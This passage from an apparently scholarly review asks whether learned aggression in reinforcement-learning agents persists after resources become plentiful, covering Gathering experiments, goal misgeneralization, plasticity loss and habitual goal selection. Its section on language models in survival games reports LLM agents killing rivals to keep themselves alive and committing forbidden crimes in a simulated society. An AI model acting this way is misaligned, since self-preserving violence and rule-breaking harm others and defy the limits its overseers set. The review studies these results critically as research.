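In another experiment, Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to only one of twelve agents. That agent learned to stay in a small part of the map and drive the others out. It harvested there slowly enough for the apples to keep growing back, while the eleven unarmed agents generally exhausted the rest of the map. The armed agent collected more apples than the others.

The agent got no reward for holding territory, so the territory, like each shot, was a means of getting apples. It could also wait for apples to regrow without losing them to rivals. Perolat and colleagues had found that a lone agent learns to harvest sustainably, and an agent that can keep rivals out is in much the same position.

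The researchers then armed all twelve agents again and added walls. Harvests were much less equal when each region had only one entrance than when regions had several entrances or there were no walls. The first agent to learn to keep others out could take most of the apples for a long time. The others eventually caught up if the regions were equally rich, but never did if one region was richer than the rest.

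Perolat and colleagues also tested whether firing benefited an agent by mixing agents that fired with agents that didn't. After 3,000 episodes of training, an agent did better if it fired, no matter how many of the others did. But the group as a whole collected the most when seven agents did not fire. Attacking could therefore be the right choice for an agent, given its own reward, even when less fighting would have been better for the group.

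### Attack as a means by design

Attack is instrumental in both 2017 games because the programmers wrote a reward for apples and none for hitting anyone. Firing can acquire a high stored value, but that value comes entirely from the apples that followed. This rules out one of the earlier explanations for persistent attack, that attacking is a primary reward. An agent that fired at a rival on a map without apples would be acting on an outdated value or a generalisation from other maps, even if its behaviour looked malicious.

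*MAgent* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2017) describes similar behavior in a game that can hold far more agents. The agents learned to rush for the food first, but when two came close together, they tried to kill each other. Killing a rival left more food for the survivor.

A designer can easily make fighting an end in itself by rewarding wins directly. *Signal Use and Emergent Cooperation* (2025) describes simulated creatures that carry bricks and fight other tribes. In one version, the winner of a fight got no reward, but the loser dropped its brick and could not act for up to 50 seconds. The designer wanted more fighting, so that some creatures would specialise in attack and defence, and added a direct reward of 1 for winning. Creatures were then rewarded for winning even when there were no bricks to gain. If a creature from each version fought equally often, an observer could not tell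 from the number of fights alone which one was rewarded for winning.

Rewards can evolve instead of being set by a designer. In *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (2025), evolution determines how much reward an agent gets from food, from its own actions and from other agents. In a world with dangerous pits, agents evolved to find other agents consistently unrewarding. Allport's functional autonomy needs a process that changes what a learner finds rewarding. Evolution is one such process, but it works over generations, so it doesn't explain how one individual could come to want fighting for its own sake.

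### Injury, anger and fear

Leibo and colleagues measure aggression by counting how often an agent fires its beam. This is practical, but the count includes shots that miss and shots fired at random. At the end of training, their agents still chose a random action 10% of the time. One in eight of those random actions would be firing the beam, so an agent that never favoured firing would still fire about 12 times in 1,000 steps.

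The count also leaves out most of what an animal can lose in a real fight. In Gathering, an agent that has been hit loses only time and returns unharmed. The attacker risks being hit in return, but it can't break a tooth or bleed to death. An animal has to weigh the berries against such injuries, so it may avoid a fight that an agent in Gathering would start.

The agents don't have anger either, in the sense of a state that provocation triggers and that makes attack more likely for a while. An agent may learn to fire back at a rival, but only if doing so has led to more apples. The games therefore can't represent the pigeons that attacked when their food stopped, since those attacks earned no food.

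Leibo and colleagues took agents trained in rich environments, which seldom fired, and agents trained in harsh ones, which fired a lot, and played them against each other. When individual and common interests conflicted, the game was usually a prisoner's dilemma, in which each agent does better by attacking whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither attacked. The researchers use "greed" as a technical term for the extra reward from attacking a peaceful rival, and "fear" for the extra reward from fighting back against an attacker instead of staying peaceful. Two aggressive agents tend to take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples, whereas a peaceful agent facing an attacker gets none.

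Fear in this sense is a difference between two payoffs, and nothing in the agent needs to resemble being afraid. The definition still captures one feature of frightened aggression, that an agent may benefit from attacking only because its rival attacks.

*Deep Learning Agents Trained For Avoidance Behave Like Hawks And Doves* (Reddi, 2025) uses "aggressive" more loosely still. Two agents had to cross paths without getting in each other's way. One learned to press ahead and the other to work around it. Reddi calls the first one aggressive, though neither was attacking the other.

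### Rank and punishment

Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, borrowed their measure from Leibo and colleagues but penalized fights heavily. Their agents met in random pairs, knew only which opponent they faced, and chose to play "hawk" or "dove". A hawk facing a dove got 5 and the dove lost 2. Two doves got nothing, and two hawks lost 10 each. With these payoffs, hawk is the better choice only if the opponent plays hawk less than about 38% of the time, so an agent does best to attack opponents that tend to back down and yield to the others.

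The researchers trained 300 groups of six agents. Within each group, one agent in each pair came to dominate the other, and these stable relationships usually formed a single ranking. An agent's rank was largely arbitrary, since the 300 groups produced 248 different hierarchies. An agent at the top was therefore not necessarily stronger or fonder of fighting than one at the bottom. Small differences early in training could have decided its rank, which it then kept because the others had learned to give way.

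An attack can also benefit agents other than the attacker. In *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior*, Gao and Ventresca (2026) trained agents in Harvest, another game in which apples regrow. Agents lost 1 point for firing and 50 for being hit. The researchers connected the agents in networks and, in one condition, rewarded each agent for its neighbours' points as well as its own. In most of the networks, the best-connected agents fired more than the others at the end of training but collected the fewest apples. Gao and Ventresca interpret this as punishment of agents that over-harvest, which protects the neighbours' food but leaves the shooter worse off.

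If that is right, we can't tell from the firing rate alone whether an agent is selfish. The attacks are still a means of getting apples, but the apples go to someone else. One network poses a difficulty for this interpretation, because its best-connected agent was a neighbour of all the others. If its neighbours' losses count towards its own reward, as they appear to, every hit reduced its reward by 51 points, while an average agent in the game's basic version collected only about 48 in a whole episode. A punishment would have to save a great many apples to make up for that loss. Perhaps most of the shots missed, or the others learned to keep out of the beam. A record of who was hit, and what they had just been doing, would be better evidence than the number of shots.

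In a star-shaped network, where the outer agents were connected only to the hub, the hub learned to punish in just two of five runs. In the other three, the outer agents fired indiscriminately at one another, and the group collected less than in any other network.

### Aggression without learning from reward

Attacking can become a way to get food even if no agent ever receives a reward. In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) simulated populations that reached over 60,000 agents, each of which needs energy, water and biomass to survive and reproduce. An agent's neural network stays the same throughout its life, and its offspring inherit a slightly altered copy. An agent that kills another can eat what the victim was carrying.

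Agents that could see their surroundings evolved to attack fairly rarely but accurately, and about 75% of their attacks killed something. Blind agents attacked more often, with less stable results. The researchers regard the accurate attacks as a sign of specialised predation. But removing a competitor might also have helped the attackers, and some blind populations had high kill rates too, apparently when agents bunched together.

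These agents have no stored values that experience could correct. If food became plentiful, an individual would keep responding to a nearby agent the same way until it died, and only its descendants could respond differently. The response is closer to an inherited reflex than to anything the Q-learners do, but it spread through the population because it brought food.

*Revisiting the Evolution of Cooperation in Complex Societies* (Skaggs and Crandall, 2026) also leaves out learning by reward. It studies the Junior High Game, in which players divide tokens between helping others, attacking them and protecting themselves. The researchers wrote a set of strategies and used replicator dynamics, in which strategies that do well become more common. They then changed how much the players could observe.

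When players could see only how society as a whole behaved, the winning strategy was to keep all their tokens. When they could track how each other player had treated them, cooperation based on returning favours did well, but it did not drive out "parasites", which attack a weak target until little is left to take and then move on. Parasites settled at 30–40% of the population. When players could also see how others treated each other, societies became mostly cooperative but often tolerated attacks on weaker members. Societies dominated by players who exploited the weak in this way were often the most productive.

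In the 2017 games, how much the agents fought depended largely on how scarce the apples were. Skaggs and Crandall's results suggest that information also matters, because it affects whom an agent can safely attack. Agents that know more about each other may attack different victims rather than stop attacking. But this kind of study can only test strategies that someone wrote down, and the parasites stop attacking exhausted targets because their rule requires it. The results therefore show which forms of aggression can survive in a society, but not that a learner would discover them.

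### Language models in survival games

Some recent studies put large language models into resource games without training them on the games. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed two agents side by side with little energy and no outside source of more. Each agent could share energy with the other or kill it and take its energy. OpenAI's GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials and two of Google's Gemini 2.5 models in 50%, while GPT-4.1 and two Claude models from Anthropic never attacked.

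When the prompt described the situation as a game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17%. The reported averages imply only six trials per condition, so attacks dropped from five to one, and a difference that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. Even so, the drop suggests that the attacks depended partly on how the model interpreted the situation, whereas a Q-learner in Gathering receives no such description to interpret.

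The company Emergence ran a longer simulation in 2026, with ten agents in each of five worlds. The agents had to earn energy to survive, and the rules forbade crime. Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* reports that agents run by Gemini 3 Flash committed 683 crimes in 15 days, including theft, assault and arson, while those run by Claude committed none. SAN's *Researchers put chatbots in a simulation* adds that agents run by xAI's Grok committed 183 crimes in four days before their society collapsed. Each model had only one world, and the agents could influence one another, so a single early quarrel might account for much of the difference.

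None of these models learned to attack by being rewarded for it in the game. Their tendencies came from earlier training, and GPT-4o could attack in its first trial without ever having gained energy that way. High attack rates in such simulations are therefore not evidence that a learner picked up aggression as a means to an end and then kept it.

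## Whether attacks outlast scarcity in those games

The agents that Leibo and colleagues trained with scarce apples mostly kept firing, but their apples stayed scarce, and removing a rival still gave the attacker some time alone with the apples. To find out whether attacks outlast scarcity, an experimenter would have to train agents with scarce apples, then make the apples plentiful or worthless and keep counting shots.

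No one appears to have published that experiment. But researchers have changed other things after training, and their results suggest at least four reasons an agent might keep attacking, only one of which resembles a habit.

### Changing the game after training

Leibo and colleagues played their peaceful and aggressive agents against each other at every level of apple supply they had tested, so some agents that had learned to fight over scarce apples must have played among plentiful ones. Counting those agents' shots would have given a first answer to whether attacks outlast scarcity, but the researchers reported only payoffs.

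In *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2022) trained agents on between 1 and 10,000 maps and then tested them on 100 new ones. One of their games, HarvestPatch, resembles the game that Perolat and colleagues used, but it has six players and the density of apples varies from map to map.

The researchers also put one agent into a group of five with different training. The newcomer collected the most apples when it had trained on few maps and the others on many, and the fewest in the opposite case. Agents trained on few maps may have fired more, or may just have harvested more greedily. McKee and colleagues measured rewards rather than firing, so we can't tell.

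Other tests change an agent's partners. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) describes a game in which agents claim territory and can zap one another. Some agents got no special reward for zapping, but became fairly aggressive when trained alongside agents that got one. The test then puts these agents with unfamiliar ones. The training result shows that agents can learn to fight from their partners, but the territory is still worth having, so they may have good reason to keep fighting.

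### Frozen weights

Engineers usually stop updating a network's weights, the connection strengths that store what it has learned, once training ends. After that, the agent can't unlearn anything, however many useless attacks it makes.

The closest evidence comes from single agents that learned to collect a useful item and kept collecting it after they no longer needed it. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent in mazes containing keys and chests. Opening a chest earned a reward and used up a key, while picking up a key earned nothing. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the detours only delayed its reward.

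An outdated cached value can make the agent seem to want keys for their own sake, even if it doesn't. Suppose a training maze had five keys and ten chests. Every key opened a chest, so a learner could reasonably store the same high value for each key. In a maze with ten keys and five chests, the last five keys are worthless, but a frozen agent still has the old value for them.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) examines which mazes can distinguish an agent that pursues only chests from one that also pursues keys. The two behave almost alike with 3 keys and 10 chests, but the second should make long detours with 10 keys and 3 chests. Scarce apples are like the maze with few keys, because an agent that seeks apples and one that seeks to hit rivals both have reason to fire. The difference should show when apples are plentiful, but only if the apple-seeking agent has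 had a chance to learn that it no longer needs to fire.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a case closer to fighting. An agent collected apples while monsters chased it. It could also pick up shields, which earned no reward, and when a monster hit a shielded agent, both the monster and the shield disappeared. One agent trained on episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present. In test episodes of 200 steps, trained agents often destroyed all the monsters, but this agent kept collecting shields afterwards and gathered fewer apples as a result.

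Agents trained on 100-step episodes did not have this problem. Their training included the period after the monsters were gone, when they picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random. Similarly, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the end of a level, and it later ignored coins placed elsewhere. Moving the coin in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. An agent that had sometimes encountered plentiful apples during training might therefore refrain from firing when it finds them, even with frozen weights.

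A frozen agent still reacts to what it sees. The agents that Perolat and colleagues studied first fired when apples were very scarce, so a copy frozen at that stage might rarely fire on a full map. This would be because a full map had never led it to fire, not because it had learned anything new about plenty.

### Slow relearning

Attacks may fade if the agent keeps learning, but not necessarily soon. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that never stopped learning while it chopped trees for reward. The trees grew back faster when more were standing. At first the agent was so clumsy that chopping faster always increased its reward. Once it became skilled, it cut down nearly every tree and got almost no reward for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. In a version where trees could not regrow from nothing, it cut them all down, and further learning could not bring the reward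 back.

How quickly an agent relearns depends partly on how much old experience it keeps. Leibo and colleagues trained their agents on samples from the latest 100,000 steps, or 100 episodes. A hundred episodes after a change in the apple supply, all the samples would come from the new conditions. If an agent kept everything from 40 million steps of scarcity, only about one sample in 41 would come from the new conditions after another million steps.

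Old experience can also have a lasting effect on the network itself. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to run. After it had collected 100 steps of experience, they updated its networks 100,000 times on those steps alone, then resumed normal training. The robot had still not recovered after almost a million new steps. The researchers call this tendency to rely too heavily on early experience the primacy bias.

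In another experiment, they updated an agent nine times per step, and it learned poorly. They then gave its recorded experience to a new network, which learned quickly. The old agent had therefore gathered the information it needed but could not learn well from it. Periodically resetting the last few layers of the network, while keeping the recorded experience, often helped. On a set of 26 Atari games, this raised one learning method's average score, calculated without the best and worst quarters of the results, from 0.38 to 0.48.

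These agents overlearned from early data and never became good at the task, whereas an agent in Gathering would have learned a successful attack. The researchers admit that in practice nobody would train an agent so heavily on so little experience. The primacy bias is a reason to expect that old attacks could linger, but these experiments did not measure how long they would.

A network can also become worse at learning anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained a simulated ant to walk and changed the floor's friction every 2 million steps. With the standard algorithm PPO, the ant on average walked well until the first change and then did worse and worse, over 100 runs. Penalising large weights and regularly resetting a few little-used units largely prevented this decline.

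Loss of plasticity may not explain lingering attacks, because the ant got worse at walking instead of keeping its old gait. Even when the friction never changed, its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed in every episode. If an agent in Gathering lost its plasticity to that extent, it might also forget how to aim. An experimenter would therefore have to count hits and apples as well as shots to distinguish an agent that still attacks competently from one that fires at nothing.

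PPO is also a different method from the Q-learning in the 2017 games. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022), a thesis, tested agents that learn values, as the agents in the 2017 games do. It took copies of their networks from different stages of training on Atari games and trained each copy for 50,000 steps to match randomly generated targets. Copies from later stages matched the targets less well. So value learners can lose plasticity too, at least in Atari games.

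Researchers have not settled why this happens. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) suggests that the primacy bias could result from lost plasticity, and *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) cites explanations based on dormant units and on the shape of the error the network is trained to reduce. For aggression, the practical question is whether the agent is slow to learn in general or only slow to stop attacking.

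### Attacks that cost nothing

Attacks can also continue because nothing makes them worse than the alternatives. The Q-learner that faced worthless food stopped after eleven attacks because each one brought an injury. Suppose we remove the injury, so that attacking and sharing are both worth 0. The learner now starts with a stored value of 3 for attacking and 1 for sharing. With the same learning rate of 0.1, it attacks eleven times in a row, until the stored value of attacking falls to 0.94. It then shares once, which lowers the stored value of sharing to 0.9, and goes back to attacking.

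From then on, the learner attacks at every second encounter. Both values shrink toward zero, but neither stays below the other for long. The attacks continue even though the learner has corrected its old estimate almost perfectly, because neither action is better than the other.

Gathering gives an agent eight actions, so an agent with no preference among them would fire about 125 times in 1,000 steps, ten times the rate from random exploration alone. A neural network would follow this rate less closely, since small errors in its estimates could give firing the highest estimated value for long periods.

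A policy-gradient learner could be even more persistent. If no action is rewarded, its updates cancel out on average, so they don't systematically change its policy. If it attacked 99% of the time before the food became worthless, it may keep attacking at about that rate.

When apples are plentiful, an agent that stops to fire loses apples it could have picked. That loss was apparently enough to discourage Perolat and colleagues' agents from firing during their peaceful early phase. But those agents had never profited from firing, and an agent that had profited from it for thousands of episodes might take longer to stop.

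Making apples worthless therefore removes both the reward for attacking and the usual loss from it. An experimenter could restore the loss by adding pears that are worth collecting and that no rival can take, so that each shot would leave the agent with fewer pears. Without something like this, continued firing after apples become worthless is very weak evidence that an agent has a lasting tendency to attack.

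### Rivals that still attack

When apples become plentiful, the rival may keep firing. Suppose each agent now collects 0.2 apples per step whether or not the other is around, aiming and firing takes 5 steps, and a hit removes the victim for 25 steps. The attacker gives up 1 apple to fire and no longer gains extra apples by removing the other agent. But an agent that is hit loses 5 apples, so if firing first reliably prevents this, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of being hit is above one in five.

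Two agents that learned to fight over scarce apples could therefore keep fighting when apples are plentiful, each because the other does, while two agents raised in plenty might never start. This could happen even if both pairs had the same supply of apples and the same learning rule, and each agent was making the best choice against its partner. The fighting would be a lasting result of scarcity, but it would still be a means to an end, as it is for a person who correctly expects hostility.

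The peace could also be fragile, because an agent that stops firing as soon as apples become plentiful may be the first to lose them. In the Melting Pot territory game, a group that shares its resources fairly does much better against an aggressive visitor if its members can still defend themselves.

If the apples are worthless instead, an agent loses nothing by being hit, so it no longer needs to defend itself. Researchers can use this difference to distinguish retaliation from useless attacks that carry no penalty.

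### An experiment to separate the causes

An experimenter could train many pairs of agents with scarce apples and save copies of each agent. Copies of one agent from each pair would then play in eight new conditions, one for each combination of worthless or plentiful apples, frozen or continuing learning, and the old partner or a peaceful one. Other copies would stay with scarce apples, to check that their firing doesn't change for some unrelated reason.

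The experimenter should freeze the old partner's weights so that it stays as aggressive as before. In another group, both agents could keep learning, to test whether their fighting sustains itself. To make a peaceful partner, the experimenter could disable its beam, as Perolat and colleagues did with eleven of their twelve agents. *SocialJax* (2025), a more recent suite of such games, instead trains agents on a shared reward to make them cooperative. Agents trained this way would be more natural partners, but the experimenter would have to check that they don't fire.

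| Cause of continued attack | Worthless apples | Plentiful apples | What should reduce the attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen weights | Firing stays the same with the same partner | Firing may differ because the map looks different, but learning doesn't reduce it | Letting the agent learn |
| Slow relearning | Old preference for firing fades with experience | Old preference for firing fades with experience | More experience, or a new network trained on the same experience |
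| No cost to useless attacks | Firing may level off well above the exploration rate | Firing fades, because each shot wastes time | Adding pears that are worth collecting |
| Rivals that still attack | Defence gives no reason to fire | Firing continues against the old partner | A peaceful partner |

Attacks may persist for more than one reason, so the experimenter would have to compare groups rather than look for a single cause. For example, if an agent that can learn stops firing at a peaceful partner but keeps firing at its old one, slow relearning can't fully explain the attacks.

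The experiment also needs agents that have always had plentiful apples and have trained for the same total amount of time. Some of these should then face the same aggressive partners. If they learn to fire as often as the agents that experienced scarcity, the partners explain the firing. If the agents that experienced scarcity still fire more after a long time, scarcity has probably had a lasting effect on them.

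To test for slow relearning, the experimenter could use the method of Nikishin and colleagues and train a new network on the experience an old agent has collected since the change. If the new network learns not to fire and the old one does not, the old agent had enough information to stop. But an agent that fires at every opportunity, like the learner that never tried sharing, may have collected no experience of the alternative, so the new network would have little to learn from too.

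The amount of training before the change also matters. *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) describes a simpler experiment of this kind with an artificial agent. "Pressing a lever" earned 1 point half the time, while "leisure" always earned 0.1. After 100 to 2,000 trials, pressing the lever stopped earning points and leisure began to earn 1.1 half the time. The researchers gave the agent 750 trials with the new rewards and then measured how likely it was to keep pressing.

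In Gathering, the experimenter could make the change after 5, 10, 20 or 40 million steps. If attacks faded more slowly after longer training, the cause could be a stronger habit or a network that has lost plasticity. A separate task, such as learning to collect a new kind of fruit, would help distinguish the two. An agent that is also slow to learn this task has probably lost plasticity, but if it learns quickly and still attacks, the problem is specific to attacking.

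All groups that continue to learn should explore at the same rate. The experimenter could switch off exploration in occasional test episodes to see what the agent does without random shots.

### Why a frozen agent must fail a devaluation test

Freezing the agent's learning and making its apples worthless looks very much like a devaluation test. The experimenter changes the reward for an apple from 1 to 0 and the agent keeps firing, which resembles a rat pressing a lever from habit.

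But the agent could not have acted differently. Its network turns a picture of the game into a value for each of its eight actions. The picture doesn't show what an apple is worth, so the network produces the same values after apples become worthless. A frozen agent that planned every shot, but used a fixed value of 1 for apples, would also keep firing, so failing this test is not evidence of habit.

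The rats that Adams and Dickinson tested had fallen ill after eating the food, so they could learn that it was now bad. An artificial agent needs some equivalent, and *Predictive representations* (2024) reviews experiments on people that provide one. People first learned that one sequence of steps ended in $10 and another in $1. They then experienced a change in the later part of the sequences, and finally had to choose between the two starting points. Someone using a model could combine the new information with what they already knew about the route and change their choice at once.

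One group of agents in Gathering could similarly spend time alone with worthless apples, with learning switched on and their beams disabled. A second group would do the same with apples still worth 1. The experimenter would then freeze both groups' weights, bring back the rival and the beam, and count the shots. If the first group fired less, its agents would be applying what they had learned about the apples to firing, even though they had never practised firing when apples were worthless.

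A drop in firing after the apples lose their value is harder to interpret in a neural network than in a table of values, because learning about one action can change the values of others. A model-free agent's estimate for firing might fall only because it shares connections with the estimate for eating. To check for this, the experimenter could also train the agent to press a switch for pears. If the apples lose their value but the pears don't, planning should reduce firing but not switch pressing, while a general drop in the network's estimates might reduce both.

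Another method is to show the current worth of apples on the screen, for example with a coloured border. But showing it isn't enough if the agent has never had to use it. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they replaced the expert with a partner that always chose a wrong order, the agent kept following it and lost more and more points. The agent could see its own reward throughout, but following the partner had always worked during training, so it had never needed to react to a run of bad results.

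The border would therefore have to change during training. But a model-free agent could then store one value for firing when the border is blue and another for firing when it is grey, much as an animal could store separate values for an action when hungry and when full. In a better test, the agent would learn what a new colour means while alone, and only then see that colour with a rival present.

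Passing such a test would show that the attack depends on what apples are currently worth, but it wouldn't prove that the agent searches through possible futures. *Predictive representations* describes learners that store which situations tend to follow from each starting point and combine these predictions with the current rewards. These learners can respond to a change in reward at once without simulating each step. To distinguish them from agents that search ahead, the experimenter could also change what the beam does, for example by letting rivals stay in the game after a hit.

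### Language models under scarcity

Language-model agents can get information about current worth much more simply, because the experimenter can put it in the prompt. In Masumori and Ikegami's study, each agent received its energy level and a list of nearby food and agents at every step. The instructions also said that an agent could attack and kill others to get their energy, so the agents did not have to discover this by trial and error, as those in Gathering did.

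In the trials without food, both agents began with 20 units of energy, and even standing still used 1 unit per step. Killing the other agent could therefore extend an agent's life by perhaps 20 steps. Some agents explained an attack by writing that they needed energy to survive. These explanations don't prove what caused the attacks, but the setup did give the agents a reason to attack.

Masumori and Ikegami suggest that language models learn ways of reasoning about survival from the human writing they train on. They also describe the results as evidence of genuine survival instincts, which seems too strong for a few trials in which the prompt stated the danger and offered killing as a remedy. They found similar behaviour in preliminary tests with milder wording, such as "attack" without "kill", so the choice of words is probably not the whole explanation. The models they tested date from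 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

A longer simulation had up to 60 agents and food that grew back. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes attacked there as well, so aggression was not confined to the trials without food. This doesn't show that aggression outlasted scarcity, because the agents had not first learned to attack while starving and then moved to a place with food. They may have tended to attack from the beginning.

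A language model's weights don't change during the game, so anything it carries over from scarcity has to be in its prompt. In this study, the prompt includes a short memory that each agent writes for itself, covering only the last three steps. An experimenter could let an agent attack while food is scarce, then supply plenty of food and compare it with a new agent with a blank memory. If the first agent attacks more, erasing its memory should remove the difference. If both attack equally often, the earlier scarcity isn't causing the attacks.

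*The Energy Society* (2026) includes parts of such an experiment. Its five agents do jobs to earn energy, and separate experiments remove their memory or cut the number of jobs from 12 to 6 per round. When jobs were scarce, two of the agents took on more hard jobs and handled them better. Scarcity doesn't necessarily make every agent do worse, so an experimenter should check whether an agent was short of energy before treating its attacks as a response to need.

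An experimenter could also tell a language model that energy no longer runs out. If the model stopped attacking at once, its attacks would have depended on the value of energy, which is what a devaluation test checks. If it kept attacking, it might have misinterpreted the announcement, treated it as false, or continued a story about enemies that it had already begun. None of these would be a habit formed by rewarded attacks, because the game never trained the model to attack.

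## Planners that choose goals by learned value

Planners rarely follow an action through to its last result. They usually look a few steps ahead and use stored values for everything after that, and those values can be out of date. A planner can therefore keep attacking after it learns that food is worthless, although an agent that worked out all the consequences of each attack should stop immediately. This means outdated aggression is not limited to model-free learners, and may persist even as animals or machines get better at planning.

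### Where the search stops

Suppose the animal at the food patch looks one step ahead. Attacking carries a penalty of 1 and leads to a state, "rival gone", with a stored value of 3 because the animal has usually eaten well there. Sharing carries no penalty and leads to a state with a stored value of 1. Attacking is therefore worth 3 − 1 = 2 and sharing is worth 1, so the animal attacks.

Then food becomes worthless. A full planner looks all the way to the meal, compares −1 for attacking with 0 for sharing, and shares. The one-step planner stops at "rival gone", where the stored value is still 3, so it compares 2 for attacking with 1 for sharing, as before, and attacks. It still predicts the result of attacking correctly, and its only error is the outdated value it assigns to being alone with the berries.

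Searching one step further would correct the mistake, if the animal knows that it no longer wants berries. Planning therefore protects against outdated aggression only if the search reaches the outcome whose value has changed. It protects least when the reward for an attack comes late, as when a fight over territory brings food for the rest of the season.

The one-step planner still differs from a learner that stores a value for each action:

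| Change at the patch | Learner with stored action values | One-step planner | Full planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food becomes worthless | Attacks at first | Attacks at first | Shares at once |
| Food keeps its value, but the animal sees that attacking now costs 3 | Attacks at first | Shares at once | Shares at once |
| Food is worthless, and the animal could also keep the rival out with a branch, at a cost of 0.5 | Attacks at first | Uses the branch | Shares at once |

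The last row matters most for interpreting behaviour. The one-step planner has never used a branch before, but it predicts that the branch leads to "rival gone", and 3 − 0.5 is better than 3 − 1. The 3 is an old estimate of the value of "rival gone". An observer who watched the planner invent new ways to get rid of rivals when it had no use for the food could easily conclude, wrongly, that it wanted them gone as an end in itself.

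If the one-step planner keeps learning, at the earlier learning rate of 0.1, it makes the same eleven useless attacks as the Q-learner before it stops for good. But it can also learn without attacking. If it finds no rival at the patch four times and gets nothing from the berries, the stored value of "rival gone" falls to 1.97. Attacking is then worth 0.97, so the animal shares the next time it meets the rival. A learner that stored a value only for attacking would learn nothing about attacking from those four visits.

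### Planning under time pressure

There is experimental evidence that people stop planning early in this way. In *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016) gave 30 people about 400 trials of a three-stage task. At each of the first two stages, participants chose between two images, each of which led to one place 70% and to another 30% of the time. One of the four final places contained a point, which stayed there for about five trials and then moved.

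The informative trials were those in which someone's first choice led to its usual place, but an unusual transition at the second stage then led to the point. A full planner should switch its first choice next time, because the other image offers a better route to the final place where the point was earned. Someone who plans one step and then uses stored values should repeat the first choice, because it usually leads to the second-stage place that has just gained value.

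Half of the participants had two seconds for each choice and half had 0.7 seconds. Both groups mixed full and shortened planning, and full planning was stronger in the group with more time. The best-fitting models included no purely habitual first choices. The details are less certain because each group had only 15 people. For example, shortened planning was stronger in the hurried group after trials that earned a point, but not after trials that didn't.

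The experiment did not involve fighting. If time pressure has the same effect in a fight, an animal with a rival running at it would have trouble planning far ahead. Even an animal that can plan well may then attack based on an old value estimate, but share with the same rival when it has more time.

### Choosing a goal out of habit

A stored value can also determine which goal a planner pursues. In *Habitual control of goal selection in humans* (2015), Fiery Cushman and Adam Morris proposed that people choose some goals by habit and then plan how to reach them. This would save a good deal of effort because people would not have to reconsider each time whether those goals are worth pursuing. A journalist, for example, could seek interviews out of habit and plan only how to get each one.

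Testing the idea required separating a reward's effect on a goal from its effect on an action. Participants chose between two actions drawn from a set of four. Some actions usually led to a blue state and others to a red one, but every action had the same small chance of leading to a green state instead.

Suppose someone chooses action 1, which usually leads to blue, but lands on green by chance and gets a reward there. A planner should ignore this reward when choosing between actions, because all four are equally likely to lead to green. A model-free learner that stores values for actions should become more likely to choose action 1 again. Neither should come to favour action 3, which also usually leads to blue but which the person did not choose.

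Across several experiments, people became more likely to choose action 3. The reward had apparently strengthened the goal they were pursuing when they received it, even though they had not reached that goal. Similarly, someone who often set out to drive a rival away, and often ate afterwards, might develop a habit of choosing that goal, while still planning how to achieve it each time.

This type of aggression would be hard to recognise as habitual because the actions can vary, and we expect a habit to look the same each time. A person with a habitual goal could shout at one rival, threaten a second and spread rumours about a third. The choice of goal is inflexible, but an observer has to infer it.

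Another possible explanation for behaviour in tasks of this kind is that people string actions together and plan with the whole sequence as a unit. An animal might treat "charge, then eat" as one action and plan only whether to start it. In *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, Morris and Cushman report two experiments that separated this kind of planning from model-free learning, and found that people do both. Rigid behaviour in a planner can therefore come from a routine sequence of actions as well as from a stored value.

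### How long a rewarded goal lasts

Cushman and Morris measured how a recent reward changed later choices. To count as a habit, a goal would also have to persist after its rewards stopped. Ballard, Waskom and colleagues (2024) tested for this in 86 people in *Reward Reinforcement Creates Enduring Facilitation of Goal-directed Behavior*. The participants watched moving coloured shapes and judged their colour, shape or direction, depending on a symbol in the middle of the display. A correct answer had an 85% chance of earning money under one of these rules and a 15% chance under the other two.

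After six blocks of trials and a six-minute break, the participants did two more blocks, knowing they could no longer earn anything. They were still more accurate, and about 1.7% faster, with the rule that had paid well. Ballard and colleagues found no reliable sign of another of their predictions, that people would find the other rules harder to apply in stretches that also used the well-paid rule.

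These results only partly support the idea of a habitual goal. Past rewards had a lasting effect, but people did not become rigid. The task also measured how well people pursued a goal that the symbol had set for them, and a person could pursue an old goal more quickly without being more likely to choose it. In addition, one training session is short compared with years of successful bullying.

Goals of avoiding harm may last longer than goals of seeking reward. *Humans perseverate on punishment avoidance goals in multigoal reinforcement learning* describes a task in which people saw before each choice whether to seek reward or avoid punishment. On reward trials, the punishing feature did not affect their points, but they tended to keep avoiding it. If the same is true of fights, someone who learned to attack to avoid getting hurt may keep that goal longer than someone who learned to attack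 for food keeps theirs.

### Evolving a taste for punishment

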